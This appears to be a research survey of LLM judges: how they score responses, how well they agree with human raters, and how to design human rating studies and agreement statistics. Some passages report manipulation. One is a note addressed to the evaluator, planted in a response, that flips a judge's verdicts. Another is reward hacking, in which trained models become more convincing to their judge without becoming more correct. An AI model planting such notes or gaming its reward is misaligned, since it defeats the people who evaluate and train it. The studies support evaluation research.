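# LLM judges: how manipulated responses fool them and how well they agree with human raters

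## What an LLM judge does and what can go wrong

An LLM judge is a language model that scores, compares or classifies responses, usually ones written by other language models. It does work that human raters used to do, such as deciding which of two chatbot answers is more helpful or whether a reply is dangerous. Human raters are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures, which count the words a response shares with a reference text, are cheap but fail on questions that have many good answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and gave it its first systematic test. Developers now use LLM judges to rank models, train them and check that they are safe, so a judge's mistakes can distort rankings or affect how the next model behaves.

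### What the judge receives and returns

Suppose two responses answer this question: "A shop raises a price of €80 by 25% and later cuts the new price by 25%. What does the item cost now?" Response A is just "€75." Response B gives €80, with the explanation that the 25% rise and the 25% cut cancel out. A is right because the cut applies to €100, but B looks more carefully thought out.

In pairwise judging, the judge receives the question, both responses and an instruction to choose the better one, and it returns A, B or a tie. In pointwise judging, it receives one response and a scale, and it returns a score, such as 4 out of 10 for B. In either case, the judge's output on one item is called its verdict.

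A rubric divides the score among written criteria. If it gives six points for the correct price and four for an explanation, A earns six, and B may well earn four for a false explanation because the rubric doesn't require a correct one. In reference-guided judging, the judge also receives a known answer, here €75, so it only has to compare two numbers instead of working out the price itself.

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe judging with the formula R = P(X, C). The model P returns a verdict R on the responses X, given a context C that contains the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. Judging is pointwise when X contains one response and pairwise when it contains two. If X contains more than two, the judge ranks them as a list.

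Each form of judging has drawbacks. Pairwise judging takes 15 comparisons per question for six models and 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise judging needs only one verdict per response, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it can miss small differences and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes. Rubrics help some judges much more than others. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) gave fourteen inexpensive judges a checklist of yes/no questions instead of asking them to choose directly between two responses. On a benchmark of instruction following, four of the weaker judges gained 8 to 17 points, while the five strongest showed no reliable gain. Long rubrics for the work of AI agents are even harder to apply. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports substantial noise even from advanced models when they check fine-grained criteria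 for research reports and code.

A reference answer matters more when the task has a right answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of responses about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Without a reference, Subramanian's fourteen judges picked the correct response in 67% to 85% of the pairs. When given a short answer to each question written by GPT-5.6, eleven of them reached 90% to 93%. The reference has to be right, because a judge given €80 as its reference will fail response A.

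Many judges in use are not given a reference answer. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judge settings of eight popular evaluation frameworks. Excluding three settings for purely subjective tasks, 11 of the remaining 24 supply no reference answer.

### Kinds of judge

The judges in Zheng and colleagues' study were generative, meaning general-purpose models that receive a prompt and write out a verdict, often with reasons. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with discriminative judges, which developers train to turn a question and a response directly into one number. Most people call discriminative judges reward models, because their main use is to supply the reward for training another model. A reward model scores responses A and B separately, and the response with the higher score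 wins.

Safety classifiers have a narrower job. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, reads a message and outputs one label from a fixed list of hazards. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these purpose-built classifiers from LLM judges that grade in free text and from a newer type, the decision model.

TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first decision model, in September 2026. The company's own announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), described it as built for fast, structured decisions that software can use directly. The user defines a question in advance (yes or no, a choice among options, or a score on a scale), and the model returns probabilities without writing any text. For the price question, it might return 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. Competitors followed within weeks; *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026)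 lists Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with sixteen generative judges and reward models. A thousand verdicts cost about 4 cents from Jev and about $12 from GPT-6, and the median response time was 0.15 seconds for Jev and 1.89 for GPT-6. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 on tasks where the text contained what the judge needed to reach a verdict, such as checking an answer against supplied evidence. It trailed by 7 to 28 points when the judge had to work out the verdict using mathematics, code, logic or expert knowledge. The price question is the second kind of task unless the judge has the reference answer.

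The user gives up any stated reason for the verdict. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "good city". Cupertino ranked highest and East Palo Alto lowest, and there was no way to ask why. A generative judge will offer an explanation, though Willison points out that nobody can guarantee it is accurate.

### What "over 80% agreement" was measured on

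People still cite the 2023 result to justify using LLM judges in general, so the conditions behind it matter. It drew on two data sets. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. Six models answered them, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. The other source, Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Zheng and colleagues sampled another 3,000 votes from it.

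For first-turn answers on MT-Bench, they found the following agreement:

| Who agrees with whom | All votes | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pairwise, with a human | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4, pointwise, with a human | 60% | 85% |
| One human with another | 63% | 81% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 50% |

The famous figure comes from the right-hand column, which covers only the comparisons in which both sides named a winner. For pairwise GPT-4, that was 859 of 1,343, so more than a third were excluded. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie, so the judge's least stable verdicts were also excluded. The percentages are raw, with no correction for chance agreement such as Cohen's kappa.

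Agreement also depended on the difference in quality between the two models. It was about 70% when they were similar and close to 100% when one was far better. For someone choosing between two versions of the same product, agreement would be closer to 70%. The comparison with humans isn't unfair, since dropped ties and easy pairs gave people the same advantage, but the 85% figure is a poor forecast for a different set of responses. The study also largely left out safety.

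The same paper reported most of the faults researchers have studied since. When the order of two similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. When a list was padded with reworded copies of its own items, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of 23 cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 seemed to favour its own answers by 10 percentage points and Claude-v1 by 25, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to confirm a self-preference. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, sometimes on problems it solved correctly when asked separately. Giving it a reference answer reduced these errors to 3.

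Those figures are for 2023 models. Order still matters in 2026, though less. In Subramanian's tests, the strongest decision models changed 8% to 13% of their JudgeBench verdicts when the responses swapped places. Better models have not fixed the problem with mathematics, as the results under optimisation below show.

### Where people use judges

LLM judges were first used on leaderboards. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed MT-Bench scores graded by GPT-4 alongside ratings from human votes. A year later, researchers had selected 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with a fixed baseline, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes. Specialist benchmarks now use LLM judges too, but give them more guidance. *BenGER* (2026), which ranks AI systems on German legal reasoning, gives its judge the task, a reference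 solution and a rubric modelled on legal grading practice. It also checks a subset of the verdicts against several human graders.

In training, the judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Training can work well even when the verdicts are mediocre. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that finer rating scales often improved the trained model without consistently making the judge more accurate, presumably because finer scores provide more information for training. Developers also use judges to filter training data, keeping the examples that score well.

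In safety testing, a judge decides whether each attempt to draw harmful output from a model succeeded, and the share of successes is the attack success rate. A judge that misses harmful replies lowers this rate and makes the model look safer than it is, while one that flags harmless replies raises it and makes the attack look stronger. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge supplied with a widely used safety benchmark had accuracy as low as 45% on one small model's replies to plain harmful requests.

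Al Masoud and colleagues add AI-assisted review to the list of uses. Screening papers or job applications differs from the other uses because the person who wrote the text has a personal stake in the verdict. Willison hopes nobody will rank job applicants with Jev, because a number alone could hide all kinds of bias.

### Agreement, correctness and resistance

Saying that an LLM judge "works" can mean at least three things: its verdicts match human labels, they are correct when the question has a factual answer, or they don't change when someone alters a response without improving it. People often cite evidence for one of these as if it supported the others.

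A judge can agree with human raters without being correct or resistant to manipulation. If most raters hurry through the price question and choose B, a judge that also chooses B agrees with them but is wrong. If the raters and the judge both choose A, the judge agrees with them and is correct, but it may still switch to B once B's author adds a sentence telling it how to mark. The original comparison would not have revealed this weakness.

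Zhou, Huang and colleagues make a related distinction between judgment error and judgment bias. A judge that accepts €80 because it cannot do percentages has made an error, while one that accepts €80 only when the response has headings and a confident tone has a bias. The remedies differ, since a reference answer helps with the percentages but may not reduce other effects of tone.

In Subramanian's results, two decision models agreed with humans about equally often, but one was much easier to manipulate. A buyer comparing them on human agreement alone would have had no reason to prefer either. DReX-Max and Mercury-Decide matched human choices on 85.9% and 85.0% of 313 MT-Bench pairs, a difference of about three pairs, and their accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark was 88.3% and 88.5%. Subramanian then took pairs from that benchmark and from JudgeBench and added a note addressed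 to the evaluator at the end of the worse response. The note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts but 49% of Mercury-Decide's.

### How much pressure the judge is under

How much a judge's lack of resistance to manipulation matters depends on where the responses come from. It matters least for ordinary responses, written with no judge in mind. The judge's errors and biases still affect its verdicts, but nothing is steering the responses towards them. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with human raters on responses like these.

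Manipulation is more likely when the writer wants a high score. An applicant or a developer entering a leaderboard can lengthen a response, polish its formatting, or inject an instruction to the judge, as in Subramanian's test. Such writers often have to guess what will work, because they get one attempt and can't see the score.

A search over many answers can find ones that fool a judge, without anyone guessing what will work or intending to deceive. Gozel had a model write small programs in batches of eight over twelve rounds, scored them with visible tests and a judge in its documented default setup, and used the best two from each batch as the starting point for the next. On one task, 90 of the 96 programs scored well while failing tests that the search could not see, and a second run gave 93 of 96. None contained an injected instruction. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had described the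 faulty line accurately and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. This was the worst of four tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the start, so there was nothing to exploit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an automatic optimiser raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% largely by imitating wording that the judge rewarded.

Training a model on a judge's verdicts puts the most pressure on the judge's weaknesses, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics with their own verdicts as the reward and no reference answers. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. Padding does not explain this reward hacking, since the trained model's wrong answers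 were on average shorter than before. Zhou had deliberately kept the models from reasoning at length, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When the models could reason at length and got most problems right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy fell to around 0.1.

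## Collecting human ratings to check the judge against

A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time may be nearly perfect or fairly poor, depending on who rated which items. Most of the choices that determine what that figure means are made before rating starts, and mistakes in them are hard to fix later.

### Which items to sample

The items people rate should come from the responses the judge will evaluate in actual use. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of pairs in which one response is clearly better and on 70% of close pairs. On a test set with 80% easy pairs, agreement is 90%. If 80% of the pairs in actual use are close, the same judge will agree with people on 75% of them overall. Using a public set such as MT-Bench saves work and allows comparison between judges, but its mix of easy and close pairs reflects the six models that answered it in 2023.

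This kind of mismatch is called distribution shift, and it can arise within a single product. Since March 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has turned 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these comparisons involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding than the rest. Ratings also go out of date. When Arena launched a reward model trained on its votes in July 2026, it called human preferences "a moving target" and observed that obvious failures become less common as models improve. An old test set is therefore probably too easy. If a judge will supply rewards in training, some test items should come from late in a training run, when training has already adapted the responses to the judge.

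A random sample gives a fair average but may contain only a handful of rare cases, such as responses in a minority language. Sampling more of these provides enough to study, as long as the overall figure weights them by their true share. Arena reduces the weight of its most frequent prompts by keeping only a limited number of votes on each, which removes about 10% of all votes. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but an estimate of how often a judge errs in daily use should keep the repeats, because they are part of that use.

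If people rate only the replies a judge has flagged, their labels can reveal its false positives but not its misses. This limit also affects an audit discussed below, in the section on where judge and raters disagree. Rating only flagged replies is especially tempting in safety work, where harmful replies are rare and a random sample would be mostly harmless. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies as harmful and people confirm 80 of them. The judge looks 80% accurate, but if 45 of the 900 unread replies are also harmful, it caught only 80 of 125 harmful replies, or 64%. Sampling unflagged replies as well makes it possible to estimate the misses. If people read 150 of them at random and find nothing harmful, the rate of harm among unflagged replies is probably below 2%, which still allows for up to 18 misses in 900.

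### Who rates, and how many people per item

Crowd raters are cheap and easy to find, and they may resemble a general chatbot's users. Specialists cost more, but they can spot a wrong dose or a misread statute.

The choice of raters can change how good a judge appears. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, used SummEval, a set of summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored. They converted the scores into choices between A, B and a tie, then hid one rater's choices at a time and tried to predict them. A majority vote of the other raters predicted 64.7% of the crowdworkers' choices but only 44.8% of the experts'. When adjusted for each rater's habits, predictions from the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, matched 59.5% of the experts' choices but only 39.2% of the crowdworkers'. Guessing among the three options would match about 33%.

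This is a good reason not to pool experts and crowdworkers. It doesn't prove that the experts were right, and with five crowdworkers to three experts, the majority was bound to lean towards the crowd. Whoever checks a judge should decide whose standard it is meant to apply and recruit those people as raters.

If the human raters need to be specialists, screening the judges first can save their time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students before involving any expert. The screening found responses that had been cut off, and hallucination flags from one judge that no other judge supported. DeShong and colleagues have not yet done the expert stage, and they warn that judges can agree with each other because they share a bias.

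For a fixed number of ratings, using more raters per item means rating fewer items. One rater per item covers the most items but doesn't show where people disagree. Two raters can reveal a disagreement but not settle it, and three usually produce a majority. If each rater picks the better of two responses 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. At that accuracy, a flawless judge would match a single rater on only 80% of items, so the next section compares judges with a matched human baseline.

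Assuming that raters make independent errors is optimistic. If they all prefer longer responses, adding a fourth and fifth rater will only make the wrong label look more reliable.

### What raters see, and whether they may call a tie

Raters need the same question, responses, rubric and reference answer as the judge, or the two will be doing different tasks. They should not see the judge's verdict. Correcting a verdict is quicker than forming one, but a rater in a hurry may accept a plausible one, which inflates agreement. In DeShong and colleagues' plan, the experts grade independently, without seeing the judge's scores. Model names should also be hidden. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards its rankings.

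The order of the responses should be random, both for the judge and for human raters. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reused a benchmark that always showed the better response first. They shuffled the order, because a judge that preferred the first position would have looked accurate. Arena found that human voters also favoured one position, the left, in the chats that it had turned into comparisons. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from its scores.

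Whether to allow ties is harder to settle. Forbidding them stops raters from avoiding difficult decisions, but Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices conceal how many people see no real difference. Let *u* be the share who see a tie and *q* the share of the others who prefer A. The true proportions are then *u* for a tie, (1 − *u*)*q* for A and (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*) for B, but a forced choice yields the same *q* whatever *u* is. A 60–40 result could mean that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 90% see no difference, 6% prefer A and 4% prefer B.

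Letting raters mark ties helps when checking a judge, because a judge that picks the "wrong" side of a near tie does little harm. Offering two kinds of tie also helps because, as Arena points out, the two responses may be both strong or both weak.

### Majority label or spread of opinion

The usual way to combine ratings is to take the majority choice, or the median if raters give scores, and treat it as the truth. If three raters give 2, 8 and 8, the median is 8, while the mean is 6, a score none of them gave. A single label is easy to compare with the judge's verdict and filters out isolated mistakes. But it depends on who is on the panel, as the SummEval results show, and it gives a 2–1 split the same weight as a unanimous vote.

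On another view, disagreement among raters is itself informative. If people split 55–45 in favor of poem A over poem B, there may be no correct choice, and a judge that gives A a probability of 0.55 describes their preferences better than one that is certain. Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model on this principle. It estimates each rater's habits and each judge's position bias, then returns probabilities for A, B and a tie. On SummEval, the model's uncertainty rose with human disagreement, though the rank correlation was a moderate 0.40. Disagreement averaged 38% of the possible maximum among the fifth of items where the model was most certain, compared with 76% where it was least certain.

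Raters can disagree because they are careless or the rubric is vague, as well as because their preferences differ. A small panel can also hide disagreement. If 70% of all possible raters prefer A, three chosen at random will still be unanimous 37% of the time. Three ratings per item can show which kinds of item divide people, but they are weak evidence about any single item.

For most checks, the majority label is enough if the report separates results for unanimous and split items. A judge that disagrees with a 2–1 majority may have chosen the same label as the third rater, but if it disagrees with all three, someone should read the item.

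### Raters are swayed too

All of this assumes that human ratings are a good standard, but there is plenty of evidence that style sways people. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji gave crowd raters, experts and LLM judges answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested fake references and rich formatting, and according to Lukassen and colleagues' summary, both swayed human judges as well as LLM judges. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which covers a separate voting platform and models from 2025, also found strong user preferences for length and formatting.

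Chatbot Arena has tried to measure the effect and subtract it. Its rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the prediction:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, the β terms are the two models' strengths, *z* holds the differences between the responses in four style features (length, headers, bold text and lists), and γ holds the weight of each difference. LMSYS divided each difference by the two responses' total, so that a difference between 20 and 40 words counts for far more than one between 500 and 520, and then normalised the results to make the weights comparable.

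Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If two models are equally strong, one unit of length difference on this scale gives the longer response a 56% chance of winning. This length effect applied to every vote. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

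These numbers describe correlations. Longer responses might win because they contain reasoning that the question needs, in which case controlling for length removes some real quality. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight on lists was 0.111, more than three times higher than with length included, presumably because responses with lists also tend to be long. LMSYS wanted to run randomised trials to separate the causes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to emotional tone, but the analysis was still observational.

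Arena still uses style control, though it dropped the adjustment from its search leaderboard in August 2025 after noticing that style had different effects there. This suggests that the adjustment was standard elsewhere. Arena has since added a filter for voters with statistically anomalous patterns, alongside the 2026 corrections for position and company.

However, style control can't correct a small set of human labels, because it adjusts a model's average over thousands of votes and doesn't identify which votes would have been different without the styling. Someone checking a judge could instead run a small version of the trial that LMSYS had in mind, showing randomly chosen raters the same responses with the formatting removed. If their choices change, formatting is the cause.

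Whether the effect is a fault depends on what the judge is used for. Arena seems right to argue that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, because clear communication matters in a chat, and that the deeper worry is style that obscures errors. A judge meant to predict which reply users will like should favor headings as much as users do, but a judge of medical advice should not. If a confident tone sways both the raters and the judge, high agreement between them will hide the problem.

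### When correctness can replace preference

For tasks with known correct answers, researchers can avoid the raters' weaknesses by checking the judge against those answers instead. Each pair in JudgeBench contains one correct and one incorrect response, and the correct one counts as better regardless of which one people would prefer. Anyone with an answer key can build similar pairs by having one model answer each question several times, marking the answers, and pairing a correct one with an incorrect one. Taking both from the same model keeps their styles fairly similar.

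People's preferences can be a poor guide to correctness, even in large datasets. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, weighted at 25% by default. Search agents checked more than two million claims from real conversations and estimated the probability that each was true. Across models, factuality had only a weak positive correlation with popularity. People generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. LLM judges, at least older ones, have a similar problem. In 2024, *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of model quality.

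A judge that predicts votes well may be no better at recognising true answers. Arena's reward model predicted human preferences 8–10% more accurately than frontier LLM judges such as GPT-5, but Arena had trained it on millions of votes, and the comparison measured accuracy against votes.

Correctness can't always replace preference. Poems have no answer key, and a reply to a factual question can be accurate but useless. Arena keeps human votes in its combined ranking because a model can avoid false claims by refusing to say anything informative. Automated checking doesn't remove the need for human labels either, since Arena calibrated its search agents on a set of verified annotations. The practical approach is to use an answer key or a program for whatever can be checked and ask people about the rest. The two results should be kept separate, because a single average could hide that a judge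 is good at assessing preference but poor at arithmetic.

### A plan for 300 items and three raters

Suppose a team wants to check a pairwise judge on open-ended questions. The team draws 300 pairs of responses at random from recent use. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, three people rate each pair as A, B or a tie, for a total of 900 ratings.

If the judge matches the majority label on 80% of the items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75.5% to 84.5%. The formula uses 300 because the judge has given only 300 verdicts. Using the 900 human ratings instead would wrongly shrink the margin to 2.6 points. If the team drops ties and 200 items remain, the margin grows to 5.5 points. For a subgroup of 60 items, such as coding questions, it is 10 points. Halving the original margin would take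 1,200 items and 3,600 ratings.

A fourth rater should see every item on which one of the first three preferred A and another preferred B. When two choose A and one calls a tie, the label can stand, since nobody preferred B. The number of disputed items depends on the material. Suppose the most common verdict on each item is a win for one side, and each rater gives that verdict 80% of the time and otherwise chooses equally often between a tie and a win for the other side. About 80 items will then be disputed. The fourth rater should also see 30 randomly chosen unanimous items, to find out how often unanimous labels are wrong.

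| Ratings | Number |
|---|---|
| Three raters on 300 items | 900 |
| Fourth rater on disputed items | about 80 |
| Fourth rater on random unanimous items | 30 |
| Total | about 1,010 |

At three minutes each, this takes about 50 hours. The fourth rater should be a specialist if one is available and should not know how the others voted. Items that end 2–2 are best reported separately as contested.

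The judge's verdicts must not influence which items get a fourth rating, because reviewing only the items where the judge and the human label disagree can inflate agreement. With 80% agreement on 300 items, there are 60 disagreements. If a review of those 60 changes 12 labels in the judge's favour, agreement rises to 84%. But the other 240 labels may also contain mistakes that the judge shared. If a review would overturn 5% of them, that is another 12 items, and agreement is back at 80%.

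## Calculating how well judge and humans agree

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It is easy to misread because two raters who never look at the responses will still agree on some of them by chance. The amount of chance agreement depends on how common each label is, and in safety work one label is usually far more common than the other.

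### What each statistic measures and misses

Suppose humans mark 10 of 100 responses as harmful. A judge also marks 10, but only 5 of them are ones the humans marked. The judge and the humans agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so agreement is 90%. Yet the judge misses half of the harmful responses, and half of the responses it marks are harmless.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would give:

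κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the humans each flagged 10% of responses at random, both would flag the same response 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and with observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A judge that flags nothing also agrees with the humans 90% of the time, but its chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0.

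When harmful responses are rare, kappa depends on a handful of items. If the judge and the humans had both marked 7 of the same responses as harmful instead of 5, agreement would have risen only from 90% to 94%, but kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.67. Kappa also changes with the share of responses that are harmful. The judge in the example catches 50% of harmful responses and wrongly flags about 6% of harmless ones. With the same error rates on a set where only 2% of responses are harmful, agreement would be 94% and kappa 0.21. Kappas from sets with different shares of harmful responses are therefore not directly comparable. Kappa also does not show whether a judge's errors are mostly misses or false positives.

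On a rating scale, ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can give larger gaps more weight. It also takes any number of raters and copes with missing ratings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 responses above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. For the judge that flags nothing, alpha is −0.05. Alpha estimates chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled together, so it is lower when raters use the labels at different rates.

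Alpha measures how well a whole group agrees, so it is less useful for assessing one member. Adding a poor judge to a panel of nine people barely changes it. Another drawback is that when nearly all responses get the same score, the expected disagreement is so small that a few deviations can push alpha to zero or below.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how similarly the judge and humans rank the responses. Neither it nor the ordinary Pearson correlation detects that a judge is uniformly too generous or too harsh. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its Pearson correlation with humans could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45.

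*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) had 16 managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate an AI's answers to ten business problems on four qualities, from 1 to 5. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the managers' mean scores. But the judge averaged 3.53 and the managers 4.58, and they were within one point of each other on only 57.5% of the ratings. When they rated whether an answer kept to the stated constraints, the correlation was 0.90, but the gap was almost 1.5 points. Such a judge could help to choose between two answers, but with a pass mark of 4 it would reject many that the managers would accept.

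People often translate these statistics into words using a scale from 1977, on which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are the same however hard the task is, but a kappa of 0.5 would be poor for checking sums and might be excellent for rating poems. Interpreting a kappa requires knowing how well people agree with each other on the same items.

### Why judges seem to beat humans

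Ozturk Birim and colleagues calculated a human benchmark. The average correlation between two managers was 0.16, far below the judge's 0.72, and the researchers concluded that the judge followed expert opinion more consistently than the experts followed each other. But they compared the judge with the mean of 16 people, which largely cancels out individual quirks, whereas they compared each manager with one other manager, which leaves those quirks in.

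In the earlier example, each rater is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently, so two raters agree on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the majority vote of three raters on 74% of items, because the majority is right 90% of the time. The judge is only as accurate as one human rater but appears to be six points better. Even a judge that is right only 75% of the time would agree with the majority on 70% of items and still seem more accurate than the human raters.

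A fair comparison uses a matched human baseline, which measures how well one held-out human agrees with the combined labels of the others. If every pair of managers correlates at 0.16, one manager should correlate at roughly 0.34 with the mean of the other fifteen. Using that baseline removes about a third of the judge's lead. The judge may still have ranked the answers more like the group than a typical manager did, but ten business problems are not much evidence.

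### The matched human baseline on three software benchmarks

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied the matched baseline to three sets of human ratings from earlier studies of LLM judges. The first has 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, each rated by three people for content, conciseness and fluency. The second has 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change. Six people rated how well each message described the change and the reason for it. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. For each set, the paper used the judge that the original study had found best: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

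They used the median human rating as the combined label and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. For the matched baseline, they held out every rater in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the rest. Some of the results were:

| Ratings | Judge with combined label | Humans with one another | Held-out human with combined label of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
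| Commit messages, why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, what | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Java summaries, content | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

On readability, Mistral Large scores 0.28, above the humans' 0.23 but below the matched baseline of 0.40. With only 124 pieces of code, the gap between the judge and the baseline is not statistically significant over the whole set, but it is significant on the pieces where most raters agreed (0.29 against 0.56). The judge's apparent lead on the reasons for commits also disappears against the matched baseline. Counting Java and Python separately, the judge is below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons across the three benchmarks.

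He and colleagues also treated the judge as one more rater and compared it with each human individually, without using a combined label. Humans were again ahead in all nine comparisons, and only for readability could the difference plausibly have been zero.

A single score for a whole benchmark also hides how much people disagree. When six people rated commit messages, they all gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages for describing what had changed, and to 21% for explaining why. On about half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points.

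Judges look strongest on these disputed items. On disputed messages, GPT-4's agreement was 0.63 for the reasons, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.40. Against the matched human baseline of 0.57, GPT-4's lead fell from 0.24 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. On disputed code summaries, however, matching made almost no difference. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the combined label on content was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched human figures were close to zero.

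The remaining lead may also come from how the disputed summaries were selected. A summary counts as disputed because these raters disagreed about it, so their agreement on such summaries has to be low. The selection didn't use the judge's scores, so it doesn't force the judge's agreement down in the same way.

He and colleagues tested this by treating one of the three raters as the judge and calling a summary disputed when the other two disagreed. This rater led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Because an ordinary rater had a larger lead than the model, the model's lead is not evidence of better judgment.

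The commit messages had six raters, which allowed a cleaner control. Three raters determined which messages were disputed, and the other three supplied the labels and the baseline. Averaged over all 20 ways of dividing the raters, GPT-4's lead on the reasons for disputed commits was only 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when it was treated as an additional rater, but that comparison doesn't remove the effect of selecting disputed messages.

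He and colleagues ran three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on all three benchmarks and found no consistent gain over the older judges. Each beat the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-4 at judging what had changed in a commit (0.54 against 0.41) but lower at judging why it had changed (0.60 against 0.75). On readability, all three scored between 0.17 and 0.19, below Mistral Large's 0.28. Two systems that combine several judging agents scored much higher on readability (0.52 and 0.46) but showed no consistent advantage elsewhere.

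The new models received the prompts that had worked best for the old ones, so they might do better with prompts written for them. The evidence also comes only from software, with panels of three to nine people. It still shows that a newer model's general ability is a poor substitute for checking its verdicts on the task at hand.

He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement for people who need a single number. It scores a judge on a scale where 0 is random scoring and 1 is as close as humans are to each other on average. Items count for more when the humans agree. On a scale from 1 to 5, with all scores equally common, ratings of 5, 5, 5 get a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4, 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3, 5 get 0 because random scores would be closer together. A judge that gives 4 to the first two items scores 0.60, so it closes 60% of the weighted gap between random scoring and human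 agreement.

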